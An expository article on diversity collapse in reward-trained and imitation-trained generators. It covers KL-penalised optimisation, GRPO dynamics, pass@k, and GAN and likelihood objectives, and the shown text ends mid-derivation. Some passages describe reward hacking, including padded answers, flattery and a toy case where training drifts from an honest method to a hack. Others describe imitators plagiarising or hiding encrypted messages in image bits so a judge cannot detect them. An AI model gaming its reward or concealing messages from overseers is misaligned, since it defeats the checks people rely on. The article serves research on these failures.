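# Diversity collapse in reward-optimised generators: why proxy rewards favour outputs that are easy to produce

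## Generators, proxy scores and the cost of producing an output

In diversity collapse, a generative model concentrates on a few kinds of output during training, even though it could previously produce others that were just as correct. An older name, mode collapse, comes from generative adversarial networks, a family of image models that tended to reproduce a few regions of their data and miss the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that learn from a reward. Even when many outputs earn the same or nearly the same reward, the model often settles on a narrow subset of them.

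### Generators and reward training

A generator is a model that takes a request (a prompt) and draws an output from a probability distribution over all possible outputs. A language model draws one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time and appends it to the text before drawing the next, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Generators of images, molecules or computer programs build their outputs from different pieces, but they also define a probability distribution over finished outputs.

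That distribution can be lopsided in ways nobody wanted. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to invent random people. More than one in ten were named Astrid.

Reward training repeats three steps. The generator draws some outputs, a scoring program gives each a number, and an update to the generator's parameters raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. Probabilities sum to one, so the total probability of the other outputs falls by the same amount. The generator before reward training is the starting model, also called the base model or the reference model.

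Two properties of the loop strongly affect variety. First, training cannot directly reinforce an excellent output that never appears among the samples, because that output earns no reward. Second, training maximises the average score, which contains no term for variety. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when several answers share the top score, a generator can reach the maximum average by putting all its probability on one of them.

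### Where the score comes from

The quality people want in an output, such as whether an argument is sound or a drug works, is usually too slow or expensive to measure thousands of times an hour. Training therefore relies on a proxy reward, a computable score that takes the place of that quality. Proxies come in three main kinds.

A reward model learns from human judgements how to score outputs. People mark the better of two answers, and training adjusts the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The model can then score any number of new outputs without further human judgements.

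A distance-based objective scores an output by its closeness to a target, or a set of outputs by its closeness to a dataset. For example, a program that draws a machine part might be scored by the overlap between the shape it draws and the shape on the blueprint. Someone still has to choose the measure of closeness, and two parts with nearly the same overlap can differ in ways an engineer cares about.

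An exact checker decides whether an output is correct. The purest example is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) call it a "perfect verifier" in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. An answer key for arithmetic problems is exact in a narrower sense, since it checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Papers on language models usually call scores from exact checkers verifiable rewards.

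Most reward training also includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the generator's distribution moves away from that of the starting model. Training maximises the score minus some multiple of this penalty. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the penalty keeps the generator near such outputs but does not fully prevent exploitation of the proxy's flaws.

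The penalty does not reliably protect variety, even though the starting model is varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with the weak penalties in common use, the best possible solution to the training problem often concentrates on a single kind of output. Some recent language models are trained without the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

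GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the update rule behind many of the results on mathematics and proof. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of outputs, and GRPO weights each output by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) found GRPO in most systems that learn from verifiable rewards.

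A single attempt per problem is a poor test of what a generator can reach, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A generator that solves each of two problems one time in ten has an average pass@1 of 10% and an average pass@50 of $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and drops the other to zero, average pass@1 triples to 30% while average pass@50 falls to 50%. For this reason, a gain at small k together with a loss at large k is a common warning sign of diversity collapse. This sign can miss some cases because pass@k measures only whether problems are solved. A generator that solves every problem but repeats the same solution to each one still gets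 a perfect score.

### Production cost

Two outputs can earn the same score but differ greatly in how hard they are for the generator to produce. Production cost refers to this difficulty, which takes four forms.

An output can be hard for a generator to produce because it has low probability under the starting model, because it is long or needs heavy computation, because it has many parts that must agree with one another, or because each attempt is unlikely to succeed. A home cook who wants high marks from dinner guests faces similar difficulties. A walnut stew may be something the cook makes only once a year, a stock may take six hours, a layered cake needs sponge, filling and glaze that fit together, and a soufflé is likely to fail. The guests taste only the finished dishes and might well give them all the same mark.

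The literature has no single word for this. He and colleagues write of "unlikely", "rare but correct" and "low-probability" solutions, while GX-Chen and colleagues use "low-support" on their project page. These terms all describe how probable an output is under the generator, which may not match how hard it is for a person to produce. For example, a language model may almost never write a proof that a mathematician finds short and natural.

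The four forms overlap, but one can occur without another. The chance of failure rises quickly with length. If each step of a construction comes out right 99 times in 100, a construction of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time and one of 200 steps only 13%. But a page of legal boilerplate is long and, token by token, highly predictable, and an unusual first name is rare but short. So evidence that training drops rare outputs does not by itself show that it drops long or intricate ones.

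### Hacking, learning and collapse

Training on a proxy can change a generator's outputs in three quite different ways, all of which raise the score.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score without the quality that the proxy stands for. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey the known varieties, including padded answers, flattery and invented chains of reasoning. On their account, the features that score well on a flawed proxy are easier to generate than better reasoning, but the resulting outputs are bad.

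Ordinary learning makes wrong outputs rarer, which also reduces total variety, because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) count a shift of probability from failed attempts to successful ones as successful learning rather than collapse.

A mode is a group of outputs that count as the same kind of solution, such as all proofs of a theorem by induction, whatever their wording. Coverage is the share of correct modes that the generator still produces at a useful rate. Diversity collapse is a fall in coverage that is unrelated to errors. Yu and colleagues quantify this by measuring the effective number of correct strategies.

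The three are easy to confuse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B, and the generator makes 100 attempts.

| | Correct, method A | Correct, method B | Wrong, scores well | Wrong, scores badly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 10 | 2 | 48 | 52% |
| After ordinary learning | 76 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 96% |
| After diversity collapse | 95 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 96% |
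| After reward hacking | 8 | 2 | 86 | 4 | 96% |

The score is the same in all three trained generators. A competent reader checking the outputs one at a time would catch the hacking, because 90 of the 100 are wrong. The same reader would find 95 correct outputs after ordinary learning and 95 after collapse, and could rate both generators equally good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the general point that collapsed outputs are good on the measured dimensions, so no quality measure for single outputs can detect the loss of diversity. Somebody has to look at the outputs as a set.

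Training reduces the variety of a model's answers both by removing errors and by narrowing the range of correct answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated these two effects in Olmo 3, a family of language models with public checkpoints from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt and compared the variety among all answers with the variety among the correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following formatting instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and under 10% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. Nearly all of the loss on HumanEval therefore came from the models making fewer errors.

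These shares describe a whole pipeline, in which the models also imitated other models' answers and learned from preference pairs. Olmo variants with reward training alone kept 93% of the starting variety on average, which suggests that rewards are not always the main cause of the loss, but these variants were also much less accurate. Yu and colleagues isolated reward training on mathematics and found that every trained model they could report on lost some correct strategies. The models kept between 84% and almost 100% of the effective number of strategies. The study covered one family of models, with one run per setting.

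### When narrowing matters

A lack of diversity often does no harm. Someone who needs one working program, and will use the first that runs, loses nothing if the generator can write it only one way. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight categories by what a user would count as a meaningful difference. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one answer, so a different answer would be wrong. The number of divisors of 196 is also fixed, though the method of counting them can vary. Variety matters more when a user asks for a joke, and a model that always replies with a knock-knock joke is not much use. Jain and colleagues also warn that a model under pressure to vary its answers to encyclopaedia questions could misstate history.

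Low diversity does harm when someone draws many outputs and needs them to differ, most clearly in search. On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo's Think model, which writes out its reasoning first, beat the Instruct model on single attempts by 87.7% to 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct had a small lead, 98.2% to 95.7%, which they attribute to Think's near-identical samples. Algebra problems offer a cleaner comparison between two models that were each right about 49% of the time on one attempt. The model with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from a majority vote over 16 samples, and the other gained 7.

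Diversity matters even more in discovery, because a laboratory that tests a hundred candidate molecules expects most of them to fail for reasons the proxy does not capture, and a hundred near-copies are likely to fail together. In creative work, each piece can improve while the collection becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues counted the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories among 16 from the Olmo starting model, but only about 2.6 for the fully trained Think and Instruct models. Yet a judging model preferred the trained models' stories to the starting model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Developers also use generated text to train other models, and that training data lacks whatever the first generator has stopped producing.

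The last group to lose out is users who want different things. An assistant may reasonably suggest a recipe with meat by default if it switches when it learns that the user is vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether the ability to adapt survives one-sided training. They trained language models toward one side of everyday disagreements over values, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the default answers, as expected, but the models also became worse at arguing the other side when instructed to and at recognising which of two answers expressed it. The training signal was deliberately more one-sided than a commercial developer's would be. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

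## Why training for reward favours outputs that were already likely

Suppose a generator is given a problem with two correct answers. It gives the easy one, E, with probability 0.30 and the hard one, H, with probability 0.003. The remaining 0.697 is the probability of a wrong answer, W. An exact checker scores E and H at 1 and W at 0, so E's only advantage over H is that it starts out a hundred times as likely.

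The effect of reward training on H depends on whether we consider the distribution that would do best under the training objective or the distributions a run passes through on the way to it. These intermediate distributions matter because real runs stop long before they reach the optimum. In this example the effect differs between the two cases, and papers that seem to contradict each other are often describing different cases.

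### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model's probabilities, $\pi$ for the trained generator's, $R$ for the score and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty. Training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another cannot raise $J$. That requires $R(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to have the same value for every output, and solving for $\pi$ gives the target

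$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, penalised training is nothing more than an attempt to match it: $J$ equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. Dividing one output's probability by another's cancels $Z$:

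$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{\pi^*(H)}=\frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(H)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(E)-R(H)}{\beta}\right).$$

E and H both score 1, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of E to H stays at 100:1 for every $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the looser penalty only removes W, so E approaches 99% and H approaches 1%, more than three times its original share.

GX-Chen and colleagues list this persistence of the starting ratio as one reason for mode collapse. It does not by itself reduce coverage, since H has become easier to find. The target is lopsided because the starting model was, and nothing in the objective corrects the imbalance.

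The real damage begins when the scores differ slightly. Suppose the proxy gives H only 0.9, although H is just as good as E.

| $\beta$ | E:H if H scores 1 | H's share | E:H if H scores 0.9 | H's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100:1 | 0.54% | 111:1 | 0.49% |
| 0.2 | 100:1 | 0.98% | 165:1 | 0.59% |
| 0.1 | 100:1 | 0.99% | 272:1 | 0.37% |
| 0.01 | 100:1 | 0.99% | 2.2 million:1 | 0.00005% |

In the last column, H gains at first as the penalty loosens, because the wrong answers become rarer, and then it almost disappears. The ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference in their scores. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low penalty. With that penalty, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the starting ratio by $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits.

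Switching to another form of the penalty does not obviously help. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the penalty above uses the "reverse" direction. GX-Chen and colleagues found that coverage in reward training depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how score differences compare with differences in starting probability. A "forward" penalty has a different target, but that target may also miss modes, so the common rule of thumb that reverse KL seeks a single mode while forward KL covers them all does not carry over to reward training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, stresses that this holds whatever algorithm does the optimising. A better optimiser would match the narrow target more closely.

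Under this formula, every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade individual steps of reasoning, derives the same target and draws the opposite conclusion from it, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But a generator that produces H once in 2.2 million attempts has lost H for any practical purpose, so the paper's stronger claim, that the generator cannot end up with a "low-support distribution", does not follow. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model gives positive probability to practically every finite text, yet a text can still be too unlikely to appear in a realistic number of samples.

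By the same ratio formula, for H to be as likely as E at the optimum, its score must exceed E's by $\beta\log 100$, which is 0.46 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.046 when $\beta$ is 0.01. MARA, a remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues, adds a bonus of this kind to the scores of good but unlikely outputs.

### The route a training run takes

Training moves a generator toward its target in small steps, and the size of each step depends on how often the generator produces a given output.

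In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu study the simplest version of the process. Each outcome $i$ has one adjustable number, its logit $z_i$, and its probability is $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. There is no penalty. Training follows the slope of the average score $\bar r=\sum_k p_k r_k$ in tiny steps. Raising $z_i$ increases $p_i$ and takes probability from every other outcome in proportion, which works out as

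$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)=p_i a_i .$$

The quantity $a_i$, the outcome's score minus the current average, is its advantage. Since $\log(p_i/p_j)$ equals $z_i-z_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j .$$

At the start of the example, the average score is 0.303, so E and H have the same advantage, 0.697. E's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.697, or 0.209, while H's rises at 0.0021. E's logit rises a hundred times faster only because the generator produces E a hundred times as often.

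From here Sinha, Elango and Liu argue that collapse is inevitable. A leading outcome gets larger updates, which make it more likely, which makes its updates larger still, and on their account the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially even when rewards are equal. The feedback is real, but the exponential growth does not follow. Their argument lets E's probability rise while its advantage stays put. With equal scores, the advantage of a correct answer is exactly the share of wrong answers, $p_W$, so

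$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_E}{p_H}=p_W\,(p_E-p_H).$$

As training removes W, the push towards E fades. The example has an exact solution. Dividing H's rate by E's gives $dz_H/dz_E=e^{z_H-z_E}$, so $e^{-z_H}-e^{-z_E}$ stays constant during training. The sum of the three logits is also constant, and these two facts determine the whole path the logits follow.

| Wrong answers left | E:H | H's share | Training time (arbitrary units) |
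|---|---|---|---|
| 69.7% | 100:1 | 0.30% | 0 |
| 10% | 450:1 | 0.20% | 8 |
| 1% | 1,500:1 | 0.07% | 56 |
| 0.1% | 4,700:1 | 0.02% | 510 |

Each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly ten times as long as the last and multiplies the ratio by a little over three. The ratio never stops growing, so "inevitable" fairly describes the limit, but late in training it grows only with the square root of time. Most of the practical harm comes early. By the time the error rate has fallen to 1%, the chance of seeing H at least once in 100 attempts has dropped from 26% to 6%. This is diversity collapse in the full sense, even though the checker scores every output correctly.

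The drift also requires some answers to score lower than others. If every answer scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from an AI safety research group, proves the general result that, of two equally rewarded best answers, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead for as long as some worse answer exists. The same holds for any trait that the score ignores. If a model can complete a coding task in two styles that earn the same reward, training strengthens its preference for whichever style it favoured at the start.

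### How the fixed ratio and the growing ratio fit together

The ratio E:H is 100:1 at the KL optimum, but it passes 1,000:1 during training without the KL penalty. Both results are correct, because the penalty changes the objective. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation "as long as the objective remains expected return". With the penalty, the equation gains a term, and each outcome's score becomes $r_i-\beta\log(p_i/\pi_0(i))$. This lowers the score of any outcome that has become more likely than it was under the starting model, and the training updates cancel out only at the Gibbs target.

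In a penalised run on the example, the ratio of E to H therefore rises above 100:1 and then falls back. At the first step the generator equals the starting model and the penalty's slope is zero, so E's lead over H grows at the same rate as it would without the penalty. The penalty later reduces the ratio, but slowly, because the pull on H is multiplied by H's own small probability. Once the wrong answers have settled, the excess in the log-ratio shrinks at a rate of about $2\beta p_H$. With $\beta$ at 0.01 and H at 0.2%, this takes tens of thousands of units of training time, whereas an unpenalised run cuts its errors to 10% in 8 units. A run that stops at any ordinary point will have gone through the rise but little of the fall, so in practice the weak penalty does not hold H at the share it would have at the penalty's optimum.

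How strongly E pulls ahead depends on the update rule as well. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse training with a different notion of a small step, one that measures change relative to an output's current probability. Under their rule an output's log-probability rises at the rate of its advantage alone, without the extra factor $p_i$. E and H have equal advantages, so GRPO leaves their ratio at 100:1. (The abstract of the paper by Sinha and colleagues, which ties the drift to the difference in rewards, fits this rule better than it fits their own theorem.)

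Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar do not conclude that GRPO is safe. Nothing holds the ratio in place, so it shifts with random sampling. With eight attempts per group, H appears in only about 2.4% of groups, and in the rest only E can gain. The rare groups that contain H make up for this on average over many runs, but they cannot do so in a single run where H never appears.

Their analysis gives a much worse result for STaR, a method in which a generator repeatedly imitates its own correct solutions. Under STaR, the log-ratio of two correct answers changes at the rate $(p_E-p_H)/(p_E+p_H)$. In the example, this rate starts at 0.98 and approaches 1 as errors disappear, instead of fading. STaR would therefore make the ratio grow exponentially, which equal rewards do not do in the simpler model. For DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they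 derive the reverse, a pull towards equal probabilities among the preferred answers.

A neural network follows neither rule exactly. It has no separate logit for each answer, so an update that favours E also changes the probability of answers that resemble E. Geodesic states that its results depend on having one logit per action and do not prove anything about language models. The size of the drift has to be measured by experiment. On formal proofs, He and colleagues measured a bias in GRPO towards solutions that were already likely.

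In a smaller test, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move across a grid with two destinations that gave the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to destination A and seven to destination B, so a policy that used all 42 paths equally would reach A five times as often as B. After training with GRPO, even with a bonus for randomness, nearly 100% of the policy's samples ended at A. The policy had found both destinations early in training, so a failure to explore does not explain the loss of B. The result does not identify the mechanism responsible, since sampling luck alone would also favour A in most runs, but it does show that an output with a fivefold initial advantage can end up with nearly all the samples when rewards are equal.

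Geodesic's simulations isolate the effect of chance. They started with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability and updated from finite samples. The exact equations predict no drift towards either action, but individual runs still drifted towards one or the other, and each early success with an action made further successes with it more likely. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread between runs.

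### When an attempt can fail

So far H has been rare but certain to be correct once produced. Many hard outputs are hard because the attempt often goes wrong. Let approach $m$ succeed with probability $s_m$ and earn $v_m$ when it does, and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$\bar R_m=s_m v_m ,$$

and a safe, simple approach beats a better but riskier one whenever $s_E v_E>s_H v_H$. The objective has no aversion to risk as such. It would happily back a long shot that paid enough. The trouble is that many proxies cannot pay enough: an exact checker gives 1 to a dull correct answer and 1 to a brilliant one. If E already earns the maximum every time, no degree of excellence in H can make up for a single failure in ten.

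Training reinforces an approach only while its expected reward exceeds the current average, and that average rises during training. When the average is 0.303, training reinforces an approach that works half the time. Once E has raised the average past 0.5, the same approach has a negative advantage and training suppresses it, even though it still works half the time.

The final ratio then depends heavily on whether the generator can learn to avoid the failures. Suppose H's method fails one time in ten for reasons outside the output, such as a noisy laboratory test. Then H's expected score is 0.9, and the ratios in the first table apply, including 272:1 at $\beta=0.1$. If the failures are instead errors in the output itself, the optimum keeps the sound attempts and discards the faulty ones. If the 0.003 covers all attempts by H's method, both sound and faulty, the ratio of correct answers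 then settles at only 111:1. But the generator can learn to avoid these errors only by sampling H's method, and early training makes those samples rarer.

Geodesic describes such a case, in which an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time and a reward hack always works. If the model starts out equally likely to try either, training ends with it using the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first, but further training still moves it to the hack. With finite samples, some runs find the hack early, even from a starting point where the exact equations predict that the model won't adopt it during the run. The arithmetic would be the same if the reliable option were a simple, honest answer instead of a hack.

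### Three sources of bias

The example contains three biases against H, and they call for different repairs.

The objective accounts for the first. Even with a flawless scorer, a perfect optimiser and more computing power, the KL target preserves E's initial 100:1 advantage, amplifies any difference in expected reward, and assigns no value to having both answers.

The optimiser adds its own bias, which is why a run can reach a ratio of 1,500:1 when 100:1 would score equally well on its objective. The size of this bias depends on the update rule, the number of samples and when the run stops. Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, counters the bias by dividing each outcome's score by how often that outcome occurs.

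Errors in the proxy are the third source, and their location matters more than their size. Wahi notes that a scorer that is wrong by the same amount on every output ranks them as a perfect scorer would. In the example, 0.1 added to all three scores cancels out of every ratio. Subtracting 0.1 from H's score alone turns a ratio of 100:1 into 2.2 million:1 at $\beta=0.01$. Wahi also argues that, contrary to a common assumption, errors can do harm even when training keeps a generator close to where it started. A flaw near the starting distribution can be worse than a distant one, because a small change is enough to concentrate probability on it.

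A learned scorer is particularly likely to score E and H differently because it has seen many more outputs like E. However, its errors could favour H. If it scored H at 1 and E at 0.9, the exponential would increase H's probability relative to E's, and at $\beta=0.01$ the target would favour H by about 220 to 1.

A single finished generator seldom shows which source was responsible. If H has disappeared, the cause could be a score of 0.9, a long run without a penalty or a method that failed too often. Rescoring E and H with a better judge would show whether the first was the cause. Repeating the run with more samples or a different update rule would help to identify the second.

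### When a rare output wins

In Geodesic's model, the exact equations always lead to the highest-scoring action in the end, even if another action started out more likely, but this can take a long time. If H scores 1 and E scores 0.9, E's logit still rises 86 times as fast as H's at first. H starts to gain on E only when wrong answers have become about five times rarer than H, which in this example means an error rate below one in a thousand. If the run stopped at 99% accuracy, training would have favoured E, the easy answer.

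A rare behaviour can also become common when a model is trained on many tasks at once. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of reasoning about how to obtain reward, and assumes that such reasoning is very uncommon at the start. The reasoning can take over if it earns more than the habits specific to each task and if practice on one task strengthens it on the others. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be. For example, a method that is rare on every problem but useful on all of them could overtake an easy trick that works on only one. The toy model also lets some skills improve faster than others, so an approach that fails often at first may recover if it is quick to learn.

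Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The paper is compatible with the account above but does not confirm it, since it mainly covers the spread of misaligned traits rather than the loss of correct answers. It also counts against attributing every loss of diversity to the starting probabilities alone.

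## Imitating people or data: what a judge or a distance lets a generator leave out

Imitation training rewards a generator for closeness to a set of examples, such as answers that people wrote or photographs of churches, rather than for the quality of its outputs. The penalty for leaving something out depends on how the objective measures closeness. Some objectives penalise the generator for omitting items that it cannot produce or gets right only occasionally, while others mainly penalise bad attempts at them.

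### Imitators that cannot do what people do

Alignment researchers explored this problem through thought experiments in the mid-2010s. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, a website of articles about alignment and mathematics, considers a model that learns to answer questions as a person would. One way to train it uses a second model as a judge, which predicts whether a person or the imitator wrote an answer. The imitator is rewarded when the judge mistakes its answer for a person's. Suppose the people in the examples always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot. Checking a solution is easy even though finding one is hard, so the judge can identify the imitator every time.

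Detecting an imitator's failure does not give it the ability it lacks, and the pressure to pass as human can make its behaviour worse. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a person who stacks blocks into a tower in about 3 seconds, with the tower collapsing 5% of the time. A robot that learns from this person needs 10 seconds to build the tower, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly.

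The person never stacks slowly, so a slow success always identifies the robot, whereas the person's stacks do sometimes collapse. An ideal judge that sees equal numbers of human and robot trials is right 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and 100% of the time if it always succeeds slowly. The best imitation is therefore to fail every time. Log-likelihood, which scores the robot by the probability it gives to the person's actual behaviour, does no better. It favours a robot that always tries to stack quickly, however rarely that works, because slow stacking never appears in the examples.

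Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a related example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent cannot do. The judge may learn that any player who collects a star is human. Training then pushes the agent to chase stars, and it may finish with very few points even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to change the demonstrations. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human must always complete the task but tries to make the judge mistake the result for the AI system's work, while the system tries to pass as human. The person stacking blocks would learn to slow down, and the game player would stop collecting stars. This works only if the human and the system can do the task in ways the judge cannot tell apart. If the person can only walk and the system can only crawl,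 both can move, but the judge can always tell which is which. The human also needs to learn what the judge responds to, either by trial and error or from the judge's explanations of its decisions.

Having the human and the system adapt to each other helps the system complete the task, but it does not protect variety. The human's examples lose whatever is too hard for the system to produce, so the star disappears from the human's play as well.

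### Shortcuts that a judge cannot detect

The Sudoku solution, the quick tower and the star are all hard for the imitator to produce, and a judge can easily see that they are missing. Other failures are hard to detect. A model that has to make an original drawing can copy an existing picture and change a few details. The model needs only one picture to copy, but a judge would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to rule out copying. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point about a plagiarised novel, which could fool a reader far more capable than the model that copied it.

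Their harder case is a cat picture with an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of its pixels. Those bits would be random in an ordinary picture, and an encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key, so a more intelligent judge would be no better at detecting it.

An imitator may also drop a feature because it is both hard to produce and hard for the judge to detect. Original work is harder to produce than a copy, so the imitator has an incentive to copy if the judge cannot test for originality. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a judge that can assess grammar but not content, which would train the imitator to write grammatical answers whether or not they were correct.

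Arbital's page on human-imitators also describes an alternative that needs no judge, called retrodiction. The imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The imitator no longer gains by hiding messages in pictures, because any probability it gives to doctored pictures is probability it can't give to real ones. However, it is hard to tell from the score how good the imitator is in absolute terms. A perfect imitator scores 0 on a Sudoku with a single solution, but nobody knows the best possible score on an essay question, because nobody knows how predictable the person is.

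Retrodiction also has a computational drawback, because some outputs are easy to produce but hard to assign a probability to. A person with a computer can quickly multiply two large secret primes. To give such products the right probability, a model would have to recognise them, and no fast method is known for telling whether a huge number has exactly two prime factors. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar limitation in variational autoencoders, which learn by working backwards from an example to the hidden choices that could have produced it. These models can efficiently imitate only "reversible" processes. An objective of this type can therefore neglect outputs that are easy to produce but hard to trace back to the choices that produced them.

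### A rare, intricate item under different objectives

Retrodiction is better known as maximum likelihood, a standard way to train generators on data. To see how it differs from its main alternatives, suppose a generator learns to draw dinner plates from photographs in which 90% of the plates are plain and 10% have an intricate painted rim.

The simplest objective is squared error, which suits a model that gives one answer to each prompt. Take a pixel that is black on the painted rim (counted as 1) and white on the plain one (counted as 0). If the model always draws it white, the average squared error is 0.1. If it draws the pixel a very light grey, at 0.1, the error is

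$$0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09,$$

the lowest possible value. The best drawing is a plain plate with a faint ghost of the pattern, which matches no real plate. Under absolute error the best value is 0, so the pattern vanishes altogether.

Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, reproduces an example of averaging from a model that predicts the next frame in a video of a moving head. The head could end up in many slightly different positions, and the average over them has blurry eyes and almost no ears. When the researchers added an adversarial judge to the training, the model produced a sharp face.

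The other objectives apply to generators that draw their outputs at random. Write $P(x)$ for the share of item $x$ in the data and $Q(x)$ for its share in the generator's output. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare the two directions of KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

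which grows without limit as the generator's probability for a real item falls to zero. Fake items cost almost nothing directly. Reversing $P$ and $Q$ reverses these priorities. A generator that draws only plain plates then pays a penalty of just $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.105, while one that ever draws something absent from the data pays an infinite one.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a judge, usually called a discriminator. If the judge is ideal, the original GAN objective amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $P$ and from $Q$ to their midpoint. Arjovsky and Bottou call it a "symmetric middle ground" between the two KL directions.

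Now let production cost enter. Suppose the generator attempts a painted rim in a share $a$ of its drawings, and each attempt succeeds with probability $s$. A failed attempt is a smear that matches no real plate. The average log-likelihood of the photographs is

$$0.9\log(1-a)+0.1\log(sa).$$

The factor $s$ only adds a constant, so the best value of $a$ is 10% regardless of how often attempts fail. The other two objectives lead to very different values.

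| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts under maximum likelihood | Attempts under an ideal GAN judge | Attempts under reversed KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 7.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.16% | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | practically 0 | 0 |

All three objectives give the same result when attempts never fail, but their results diverge as the painted rim becomes harder to draw. At a success rate of 1%, a generator trained by maximum likelihood still attempts the rim, and nearly a tenth of its output is smears. A generator trained with the GAN objective avoids the smears by no longer attempting the rim.

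The judge's scores explain why. As Arjovsky and Bottou show, an ideal judge gives item $x$ the score

$$D^*(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

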